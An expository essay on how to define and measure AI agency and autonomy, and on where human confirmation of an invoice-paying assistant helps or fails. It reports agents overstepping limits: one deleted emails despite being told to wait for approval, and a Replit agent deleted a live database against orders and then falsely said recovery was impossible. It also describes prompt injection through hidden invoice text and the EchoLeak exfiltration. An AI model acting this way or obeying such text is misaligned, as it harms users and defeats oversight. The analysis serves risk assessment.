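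Kagan and colleagues object that an account based on outward capacities may still count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent. They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they process information. The simplest systems respond directly to their input. Others also have an internal memory but always process information by the same rules. In the most complex class, the system's own activity changes the rules themselves. They consider this last kind of processing necessary but not sufficient for agency. A language model whose parameters don't change while it is in use would probably fall into the middle class, even if it keeps a long record of past invoices. Their criterion would therefore exclude many systems now sold as agents.

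According to Ranisch and Salloch, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes each system's agency with a profile instead of a single threshold. The profile has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the power to bring about effects), planning and intentionality. The assistants in A and C might differ only in autonomy and efficacy. A profile doesn't give the yes or no answer that someone needs when deciding whether a rule for agents covers a product. But a rule can set a threshold on the relevant dimension, and a profile shows which one that is.

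These accounts differ widely in what they require for agency, and AI researchers tend to use the less demanding ones. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that the conditions for agency in AI are generally much looser than those people apply to humans.

### Testing whether a system would adapt

Researchers can test for goals without settling whether machines have minds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

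Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

`0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70`

If it heads left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left most of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. Heading left now succeeds 70% of the time, and a mouse that switches to the left passes the test. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

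The experimenter can work out which of these things the mouse pursues for its own sake. If the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice once getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, that would show that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

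The same reasoning applies to a fixed ranking rule. Suppose the invoice software always sorts bills by due date, with the most urgent at the top, and bookkeepers switch to working from the bottom of the list. The order stays the same, so they now reach the urgent bills last. The rule isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt to how people use the list. The programmer does count as one, since they would have reversed the order if they had known bookkeepers would work from the bottom.

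Suppose the vendor retrains a recommender every month to get more clicks. When bookkeepers start from the bottom, their clicks move there too, and the next round of training changes where the recommender places its suggestions. The recommender and its training process together pass the test. Between training rounds, the recommender may be as fixed as the sorting rule, so someone who examined only the installed software could miss the part of the system that adapts. Kenton and colleagues add that even a recommender trained on predicted clicks can adapt to how its suggestions change people, if the predictions come from past user data.

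A language-model assistant might also adapt without retraining, because someone can tell it what has changed. To test this, the firm could add a note that a supplier has stopped giving discounts for early payment and see whether the assistant moves the payment to a later date. The test works in all three arrangements, since it requires only a recommendation that can change. An adviser with no access to the bank could pass, while a fixed workflow that pays every matching invoice would fail.

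The procedure's guarantee of a correct result assumes, among other things, that every agent responds in the best possible way to each change, which real systems often don't. The procedure can also fail to distinguish a person from a machine when they share a goal. In an example where a human and a robot both served the human's preferences, it attributed all their decisions to a single agent. The same problem could arise with the invoice assistant, which is supposed to share the bookkeeper's goal.

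### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise this and show that the answer can depend on how a researcher draws the causal diagram. They propose a continuous measure based on Dennett's idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They define goal-directedness as the degree to which steering towards an outcome explains a system's behaviour. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

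To calculate it, we first need to know what pursuing the goal would look like at different levels of skill. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action `a` in situation `s` is:

`m(a | s) = exp(β × u(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × u(b, s))`

Here `u(a, s)` is the expected value of the action for the goal, and the sum runs over all available actions `b`. The number `β` stands for skill. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as it rises, the best action becomes more and more likely. For each level of success, this formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and the skill. The score is then:

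`MEG = max over β of E[log m(a | s) − log(1/n)]`

`E` is the average over the actions the system takes, `n` is the number of available actions, and `log` is the natural logarithm. For a series of decisions, the bracket contains the sum over all the decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction uses a `β` of about 0.69, which also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, which is 0.19 higher than the log 0.5, or −0.69, from random guessing.

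| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is just as predictable from the cheese's position as one that always finds it. The score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the mouse finds the cheese or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign for behaviour that does worse than chance.

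The score also reflects how demanding the goal is. In a simulated grid with a cliff, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was four squares wide. More behaviours achieve an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

The result depends heavily on which outcome we choose. A system scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, so an invoice adviser whose list nobody reads has no goal-directedness towards payments, however cleverly it arranges the list. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model against the text it writes wouldn't tell us much. For an adviser, we would have to look at what happens after the bookkeeper reads the text.

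Calculating the score requires experiments, because past records alone aren't enough. Someone has to run different policies in the same environment, which is easy in a simulated grid and much harder in an accounts department. The calculation can also become impractical in complicated environments, and a score from one set of conditions may not hold in another.

### Goal-directedness in language models

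A system may miss its goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

`GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)`

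Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and its towers actually reach 17 cm. Its score is 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues estimated those abilities by testing each part of the task separately. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks and could measure their heights only roughly, but as often as they liked. In some tasks, they had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the simulation sometimes replaced their action with a random one or showed them an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

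Most of the eight models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped it use more of its ability, but not all of it.

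The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model as well as the task. But Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and far more capable models have since replaced all eight. They also left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the simulation's responses. The findings are therefore better evidence that a model's goal-directedness can differ from its ability than of how goal-directed current models are. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that had learned in training to finish quickly might take few measurements because it was pursuing that goal instead.

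Later work has examined a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate simulated mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to its destination, it succeeded every time.

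The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Someone who assumed the model was heading for its destination would have predicted most of its moves but not these detours.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs that could recover a rough map of the model's position and destination from its internal activity. The model's moves mostly fitted this map. This helps distinguish a model with a mistaken picture of the maze from one that isn't heading for the destination. It also addresses a weakness of purely behavioural tests, in which a system with other goals could behave well because doing so served those goals. But they tested one fairly small model in a simple world that it could see completely, and reading the goals of an assistant that handles real invoices would be much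 harder.

### Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance what to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They start from a version of Barandiaran's conditions in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, these choices form a frame of reference.

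We could draw the boundary of the invoice assistant around the language model alone, in which case A, B and C contain the same agent. If we include the software that runs the tool calls, the assistant in C makes payments and the one in A doesn't. If we also include the bookkeeper, all three assistants make payments.

What we identify as the source of an action depends on which causes we include in the analysis. If an analysis of a mistaken payment begins with the bookkeeper's click, the click looks like the original decision. If we add the assistant's summary and vary its content, we may find that the click followed from the summary. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own method, which labels the direct effects of the real decision as decisions when the real one is missing from the diagram.

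Goals are also hard to define. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C might have the goal of keeping it at that temperature. Whether a system adapts depends on the definition too. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if adapting means changing its output when the input changes, but not if it means changing its rules.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. However, a measurement that depends on a frame can still be objective once we have chosen the frame. A train passenger's speed, for example, is objectively zero relative to the seat and 200 km/h relative to the track. Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined a frame mathematically or formally proved their claim, and they leave open how to choose between frames. One option they mention, from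 Dennett, is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a particular question about risk can determine both which frame to use and whether to treat advice as an action.

### Responsibility, prediction and harm

The standard theory matters most for responsibility, because blame usually depends on what someone knew and meant to do. Wooldridge and Jennings point out that a person can believe that Cronos is the father of Zeus without believing that he is the father of Jupiter, even though Zeus and Jupiter are the same god. Intentions work the same way. A bookkeeper who approves a payment to a fraudster's account intends to pay the supplier named on the screen. Whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and should have checked.

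The tests for goals do not show that the assistant has the kind of intentions that would make it blameworthy. Until someone shows that it does, responsibility stays with people, such as the owner who set the limits, the bookkeeper who approved the payment and the vendor who built the software. Dividing that responsibility can still be difficult. Ranisch and Salloch expect this to become more complicated in medicine as AI agents contribute to decisions, partly because one agent's error can become the next agent's input.

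The intentional stance and the measures of goal-directedness are more useful for predicting behaviour. If an assistant reliably pursues discounts, the firm can expect it to favour early payment even for an unusual invoice that nobody tested, but that prediction may fail if the assistant's behaviour only happened to fit the goal during testing. This distinction matters as much for an assistant that only advises as for one that pays, since both could favour discounts over keeping enough money for wages.

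Software can cause harm without having intentions or goals, since even the fixed workflow can pay a fraudster. Autonomy and efficacy are the properties in these accounts that bear most directly on such losses. To estimate the losses, the firm needs to know how much the software can pay without approval, how often the account details are wrong and whether anyone would notice in time to stop the transfer.

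## What each step from advice to independent action adds to risk

Many arrangements fall between an assistant that only advises and one that pays without asking. The firm's assistant might wait an hour before each payment so that the bookkeeper can object, or ask for approval only for payments above $1,000. Engineers have ranked arrangements like these since at least 1978, on scales that differ in what they count as a step toward independent action.

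### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles that an operator steers from a distance. Their ten-level scale is still in wide use. Here it is in simplified form, with the firm's invoices as the example:

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
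| 1 | Gives no help | The bookkeeper reads and pays every invoice |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Pay now, pay on the due date, query or hold |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Pay now or query |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Pay now" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The bookkeeper clicks and the software pays |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The software pays after an hour |
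| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | An email follows every payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The bookkeeper can look up past payments |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects the event for a report | An email follows some payments |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nobody hears anything |

Arrangement A is at level 4 and arrangement B at level 5. Arrangement C could be anywhere from 7 to 10, depending on how the bookkeeper learns about payments.

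Some steps add much more risk than others. Moving from level 4 to level 5 changes who enters the payment, but at level 6 the payment also goes through if nobody responds. If the bookkeeper is off sick, an assistant at level 5 makes no payments, which may cost the firm some late fees, while one at level 6 makes them all, including any to a fraudster. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how soon someone hears about a mistake, which matters if the bank can recall a transfer only within a few hours.

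### Grading analysis and action separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions, and a designer can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A single scale of automation would suggest that a computer can do more only if the person controls less. In the table, we compare the three arrangements with a standing order, an instruction to the bank to pay a fixed rent every month.

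| Function | A | B | C | Standing order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | High | High | None |
| Analysing it | High | High | High | None |
| Selecting a decision | Partial | Partial | High | None, because the owner decided in advance |
| Carrying it out | None | High, after approval | High | High |

The assistant in A can automate as much of the analysis as the one in C. It might read two hundred invoices, match each with an order, find the duplicates and forecast the bank balance for the next six weeks, all without being able to move money. The standing order moves money every month without doing any analysis.

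Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by its effect on people's workload, awareness of what is going on, complacency and loss of skill, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They treated the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes as secondary.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task while the researchers varied which parts the computer handled. People benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen option, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, those who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. A bookkeeper who hasn't made a payment by hand for a year may have the same trouble when the assistant breaks down.

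### The role left to the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade agents by what remains for the user to do. They describe the same agent, with the same tools, researching the economic impact of generative AI at five levels:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report.
- Level 2, collaborator: both plan and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's plan or take over a task at any time.
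- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent asks only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

At level 3 the agent might ask what the final report should look like. At level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The user can still reject it, but the agent has already narrowed the choice to one format.

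The bookkeeper is an operator in arrangement A and an approver in B. That puts B at level 4 of 5, one step below full autonomy, although it is only halfway up the ten-level scale. C is also at level 4 if the assistant refers unusual invoices to the bookkeeper, and at level 5 if it never does.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest finding an agent's level by having it attempt a set of tasks alone, then repeat them with increasing help until it succeeds often enough. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. A new tool would require a new certificate, because it creates new situations in which the agent should ask.

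*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems very differently, by how much of the program's flow the model controls. The lowest level is a "simple processor", whose output doesn't affect what the program does next. The levels above it are, in order, a router, which chooses between paths; a tool call; a multi-step agent, which controls its own loop; and a fully autonomous agent, which writes and runs new code.

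| Scale | A | B | C | Fixed workflow that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 4 | 5 | 7 to 10 | 7 to 10 |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | 1 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Simple processor or router |

All three assistants have the same rank on the last scale because the same model runs the same loop in each. The fixed workflow ranks below them, even though it sends money and A doesn't. The firm can use this scale to judge how hard it will be to predict the system's next step, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong step could do.

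### Autonomy and efficacy

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade an agent's autonomy separately from its efficacy, or power to affect its environment. An agent that can only change a simulation has less efficacy than one that can move a robot arm. The other two dimensions they grade are the complexity of an agent's goals and the range of tasks it can handle.

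The firm can change the assistant's autonomy and efficacy independently. A confirmation step reduces its autonomy, while a payment limit reduces its efficacy, as does restricting payments to accounts already on file.

Suppose the assistant in C can pay at most $500 at a time and $5,000 a month, while the assistant in B has no limit. The worst case in C is a loss of $5,000 in a month, but one careless click in B could send $40,000 to the wrong account. C may still lose more on average, because nobody stops its small mistakes.

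Both dimensions matter for the hazards that grow as the person withdraws. Confirmation reduces some of them a lot and does little for others.

### Errors that build up over many steps

If an assistant gets each step right with probability `p`, and a single wrong step spoils the result, its chance of completing `n` steps correctly is:

`P(success) = p^n`

An assistant with a 99% success rate per step has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error and a 37% chance of completing a hundred. To have a 90% chance of completing a hundred, it would need a success rate of 99.9% per step. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same process, in which a model's inaccuracy leads to a poor choice of tool in a simple system and to cascading errors in a multi-step one.

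The formula holds only if errors are independent and the assistant never recovers from one. Real agents often recover. A programming agent may run a test, see it fail and correct the code. If the assistant fixes nine out of ten of its own errors, the chance of success over a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

An agent's errors aren't independent of each other either. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, includes results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An invoice assistant with a similar pattern might handle domestic suppliers perfectly and get every foreign-currency invoice wrong. A trial run could reveal that pattern, whereas purely random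 errors would be much harder to anticipate.

Confirmation helps to the extent that the person notices errors. Suppose the bookkeeper reviews the work after every ten steps and has any faulty block redone correctly. If she notices every faulty block, the final result is always right. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that she rejects. With a catch rate of 90%, the chance of success over a hundred steps is about 91%, and with 50% it is 61%.

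Many errors happen before a person has anything to approve. If the assistant misreads an account number in its second step and uses the wrong number in every later step, the payment form will look consistent. The assistant in A can make the same mistake in its advice. Both arrangements leave the error in place but prevent it from causing a loss until a person acts.

### How much work now passes between checks

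METR uses "time horizons" to measure how difficult a task an AI agent can complete alone. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve to the agent's results to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

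If an agent has a 27-hour time horizon, someone could hand it software work that would take a person more than three working days and come back to a finished result, with about an even chance that it is correct. The agent would probably need much less than 27 hours, because the horizon measures how long tasks take people, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete.

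A 50% chance of success is far too low for paying suppliers. METR doesn't report horizons for 99% reliability, since measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If we assume that failures occur at a constant rate throughout a task, a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability corresponds to roughly 9 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. METR's curve has a different shape, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the horizon shrinks when a firm needs greater reliability.

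The estimates are also less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, recalculated METR's horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

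A bigger question is how well the results carry over to ordinary work, since METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

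These findings are consistent if models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Paying invoices is partly such a task, because software can check whether an amount matches an order but can't as easily check whether a supplier's unusual request is genuine.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each meaningful decision as the user's or Claude's. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

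A typical session had about four exchanges. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average was about eight when users controlled execution and about 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions.

More knowledgeable users let the agent do more at a time. The agent took about five actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. Expert sessions also ended in confirmed success roughly twice as often. Experts may give instructions that need less correction, or they may recognise which tasks they can safely hand over. Either way, letting an agent take many actions between checks isn't in itself a sign of carelessness.

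Fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in operating software can affect a running service immediately, whereas a mistake in draft code usually has no effect until someone uses the code. The data cover only interactive sessions with one company's product. They leave out substantial use in which nobody takes part during the session, so they probably understate how much people delegate. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards.

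### Speed beyond human reaction

The amount an assistant can lose before anyone steps in depends on three things:

`loss = payments per minute × minutes until someone stops it × average loss per payment`

Suppose the assistant in C pays twenty invoices a minute and adds the same wrong digit to every amount. It can finish the month's two hundred invoices in ten minutes, probably before the bookkeeper has read the first notification. Someone paying by hand, at two minutes per invoice, would have made five payments by then, with a chance to notice the error each time.

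In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an agent had deleted emails from Yue's inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval, but it started deleting them anyway. Messages from Yue's phone didn't stop it, so Yue had to run to the computer to end the process.

By Yue's account, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's history and dropped the instruction to wait. Yue had asked for arrangement B, but only through an instruction that the model might not keep. If the software around the model had blocked every deletion until Yue clicked to approve it, losing the instruction would have made no difference.

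An enforced confirmation step removes the danger of speed, because actions happen no faster than a person approves them, but most of the benefit is lost too. The firm could instead limit the assistant to ten payments an hour, or have it stop after the first complaint. Either measure would leave it faster than a person while giving someone time to react.

### Effects that nobody can undo

A wrong sentence in a draft does no harm if someone deletes it in time. A bank transfer may be impossible to recover once the recipient has withdrawn the money, and nobody can undo the disclosure once a supplier has read a confidential email.

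In a series of posts in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, described building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but he got it back.

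Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the failure. The company began separating test databases from live ones and announced a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes, which amounts to arrangement A. Separating the databases did not change the agent's autonomy, but it reduced its efficacy, because the same mistaken command would now delete only test data.

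Confirmation suits irreversible actions well, partly because they are few. A bookkeeper who approves two payments a week to new accounts can take time over each. But the person has to recognise that the action is irreversible, which isn't obvious from a line of code. The software also has to identify when approval is needed, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang list as an unsolved problem for agents that request it only for consequential actions.

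Backups and delays work even when nobody recognises the danger in advance. If the firm holds payments to new accounts for two days, a supplier's complaint or a call to the bank can still prevent the loss. Some harms have no such remedy. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people couldn't learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. Some researchers therefore want to prioritise preventing such harms even if they are unlikely.

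### Hostile instructions in what the system reads

A language model's history contains both its user's instructions and the documents it works on, so it can mistake one for the other. A fraudster might use white text on an invoice, invisible to the bookkeeper, to tell the assistant that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account number needs no checking. Mitchell and colleagues call this hijacking. Their example is an agent that follows an attacker's instructions to send out confidential information, which the attacker then uses to harm the user further or to find new victims.

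As with a forged invoice, confirmation would help only if the bookkeeper checked the account number against a source the fraudster couldn't influence. An automatic check against the accounts on file would provide the same protection without her.

An assistant with no payment tool can also do damage in this way. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions about a user's emails and files. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot could read the email along with the user's files and place confidential information in the address of an image in its answer. The user's software would then load the image, which would send the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said the flaw had affected no customers.

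Nobody would have had a chance to refuse, because the user saw no action to approve. The risk here depends on what the assistant can read, who can put text in front of it and where its output can go. Greater autonomy adds another risk. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that agents at the approver level may store passwords so that they can work without interrupting anyone, which gives attackers more to steal.

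### Unclear responsibility

In C, it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong payment, since the owner, the vendor, the company that trained the model and a supplier whose invoice was confusing may all have contributed to it. Grey and Segerie expect that when many people and systems contribute to an outcome, responsibility will become so diffuse that the usual ways of holding someone accountable stop working.

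Confirmation records who approved each payment and when, so the firm knows whom to ask about it. The bookkeeper may also be more careful if she knows her name will appear. But the record doesn't settle whether she deserves the blame for a bad payment. If she has ten seconds for each approval and sees only the assistant's summary, the firm has recorded her as responsible for something she could hardly control. A log of what the assistant read, what it proposed and what the bookkeeper saw would help more in judging blame, and the firm can keep one in all three arrangements.

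### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues conclude from hazards like these that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and considered how each benefit and risk would change with the level of autonomy. Some risks, such as model inaccuracy, exist at every level and grow with autonomy. In other cases, benefits and risks grow together. For example, a more autonomous assistant can help with more tasks but may also replace employees.

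They mainly argue that risk to people increases as users give up control. They worry most about safety, because safety failures can kill people and can lead to breaches of privacy and security. They also argue that AI agents aren't known to have the mental states that philosophers usually require for agency, so accepting the extra risk doesn't produce agency in any valuable sense. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, though how safe these are depends on the task and on what the people do.

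This argument relies on mechanisms and examples, and doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It also applies to fewer systems than the title suggests, since the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code beyond predefined limits. Arrangement C isn't fully autonomous in this sense if the assistant can use only the tools on its list. Programming agents now routinely write and run new code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how much weight we give to "beyond predefined limits". A ban seems hard to justify for a programming agent in a test environment with no access to the internet or live data.

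### The argument for autonomy

Autonomy saves time and money, and for some tasks it's essential. Mitchell and colleagues include among its benefits an agent that helps a blind person on a busy staircase. Such an agent could hardly wait for approval before each warning. They also note that agents don't treat people differently because of hunger, mood or lack of sleep, although models can be inconsistent for other reasons. Autonomy may save less time than it first appears to, because someone has to find and correct the agent's errors.

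Human involvement can also make results worse. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of a user who can't follow complex information and introduces errors that the agent would have avoided. The 1999 experiment provides some evidence for this. People and the computer performed worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. The experiment used a simulated control task and 1990s technology, so it shows that shared work can go badly, but not how often it does today.

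We can estimate when a confirmation step is worth its cost. Let `p` be the share of proposed payments that are wrong, `c` the catch rate, `L` the loss from a wrong payment and `k` the cost of one check. Checking pays for itself if:

`p × c × L > k`

Suppose a check takes two minutes of a bookkeeper's time at $30 an hour, so `k` is $1. Checking two hundred invoices a month then takes nearly seven hours and costs $200. If the bookkeeper catches half of the wrong payments, and a wrong payment of $4,800 can't be recovered, the check is worthwhile when more than one payment in 2,400 is wrong. For a $20 payment, it's worthwhile only if more than one in ten is wrong.

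The bookkeeper will also stop some correct payments. If she wrongly delays one in a hundred and the firm loses a $96 discount each time, that adds 96 cents to the average cost of a check, almost doubling it. The assistant's error rate must then be almost twice as high before checking the $4,800 payments is worthwhile. As the assistant becomes more accurate, human mistakes matter more by comparison, and at some point checking every payment costs more than it saves. The firm would then do better to check only large payments and new accounts.

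That calculation uses averages, so it suits losses that the firm can absorb. If a firm has $12,000 in the bank and loses all of it, it may not be able to pay wages at the end of the month, even if the average loss over several years of payments is small. For payments of that size, two minutes of checking is worthwhile even when the assistant is almost never wrong.

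## How human confirmation works and where it fails

When an assistant waits for approval, the bookkeeper has to use what is on the screen to tell the few payments that would harm the firm from the majority that are fine. She can fail by approving a harmful payment or by rejecting a good one, and both mistakes cost money.

### The loss that gets past the check

Suppose a share `q` of the assistant's proposals are harmful, the bookkeeper has a catch rate of `c`, and each harmful payment she misses costs `L` on average. The expected loss per proposal is:

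`q × (1 − c) × L`

The firm makes 1,000 payments in about five months. If 1% of them are harmful and each harmful payment costs $4,800, the firm loses $48,000 with no check and $24,000 if the bookkeeper catches half. Without a check, an assistant that made half as many errors would save the same amount. But a better assistant can also weaken the check. If the bookkeeper stops looking because the assistant is so often right, and her catch rate falls from 50% to zero, the firm again loses $24,000.

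Wrong rejections add `(1 − q) × f × D` per proposal, where `f` is the share of good payments she rejects and `D` is the cost of each wrong rejection. If that cost is a lost discount of $96, four ways of reviewing the same 1,000 payments compare like this:

| Reviewer | Harmful payments caught | Good payments rejected | Loss from misses | Cost of wrong rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
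| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Glances at each payment | 14% | 1% | $41,280 | $950 | $42,230 |
| Checks carefully | 60% | 5% | $19,200 | $4,750 | $23,950 |
| Rejects anything unusual | 90% | 50% | $4,800 | $47,520 | $52,320 |

The most suspicious reviewer has the highest catch rate but costs the firm more than having no reviewer. A catch rate therefore means little unless we also know how many good proposals the reviewer rejects.

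Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out faint signals, separates a reviewer's ability from her readiness to reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Ability is:

`d′ = z(c) − z(f)`

The function `z` turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, such as 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. The reviewer who glances scores 1.25 and the suspicious one scores 1.28, so they are about equally good at telling harmful payments from good ones, but they differ in how much evidence they need before they reject a payment. The careful reviewer scores 1.90 because she notices more.

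The theory also gives the best threshold. If we count only the costs of mistakes, the bookkeeper should reject a payment when what she sees is more than this many times as likely with a harmful payment as with a good one:

`(1 − q)/q × D/L`

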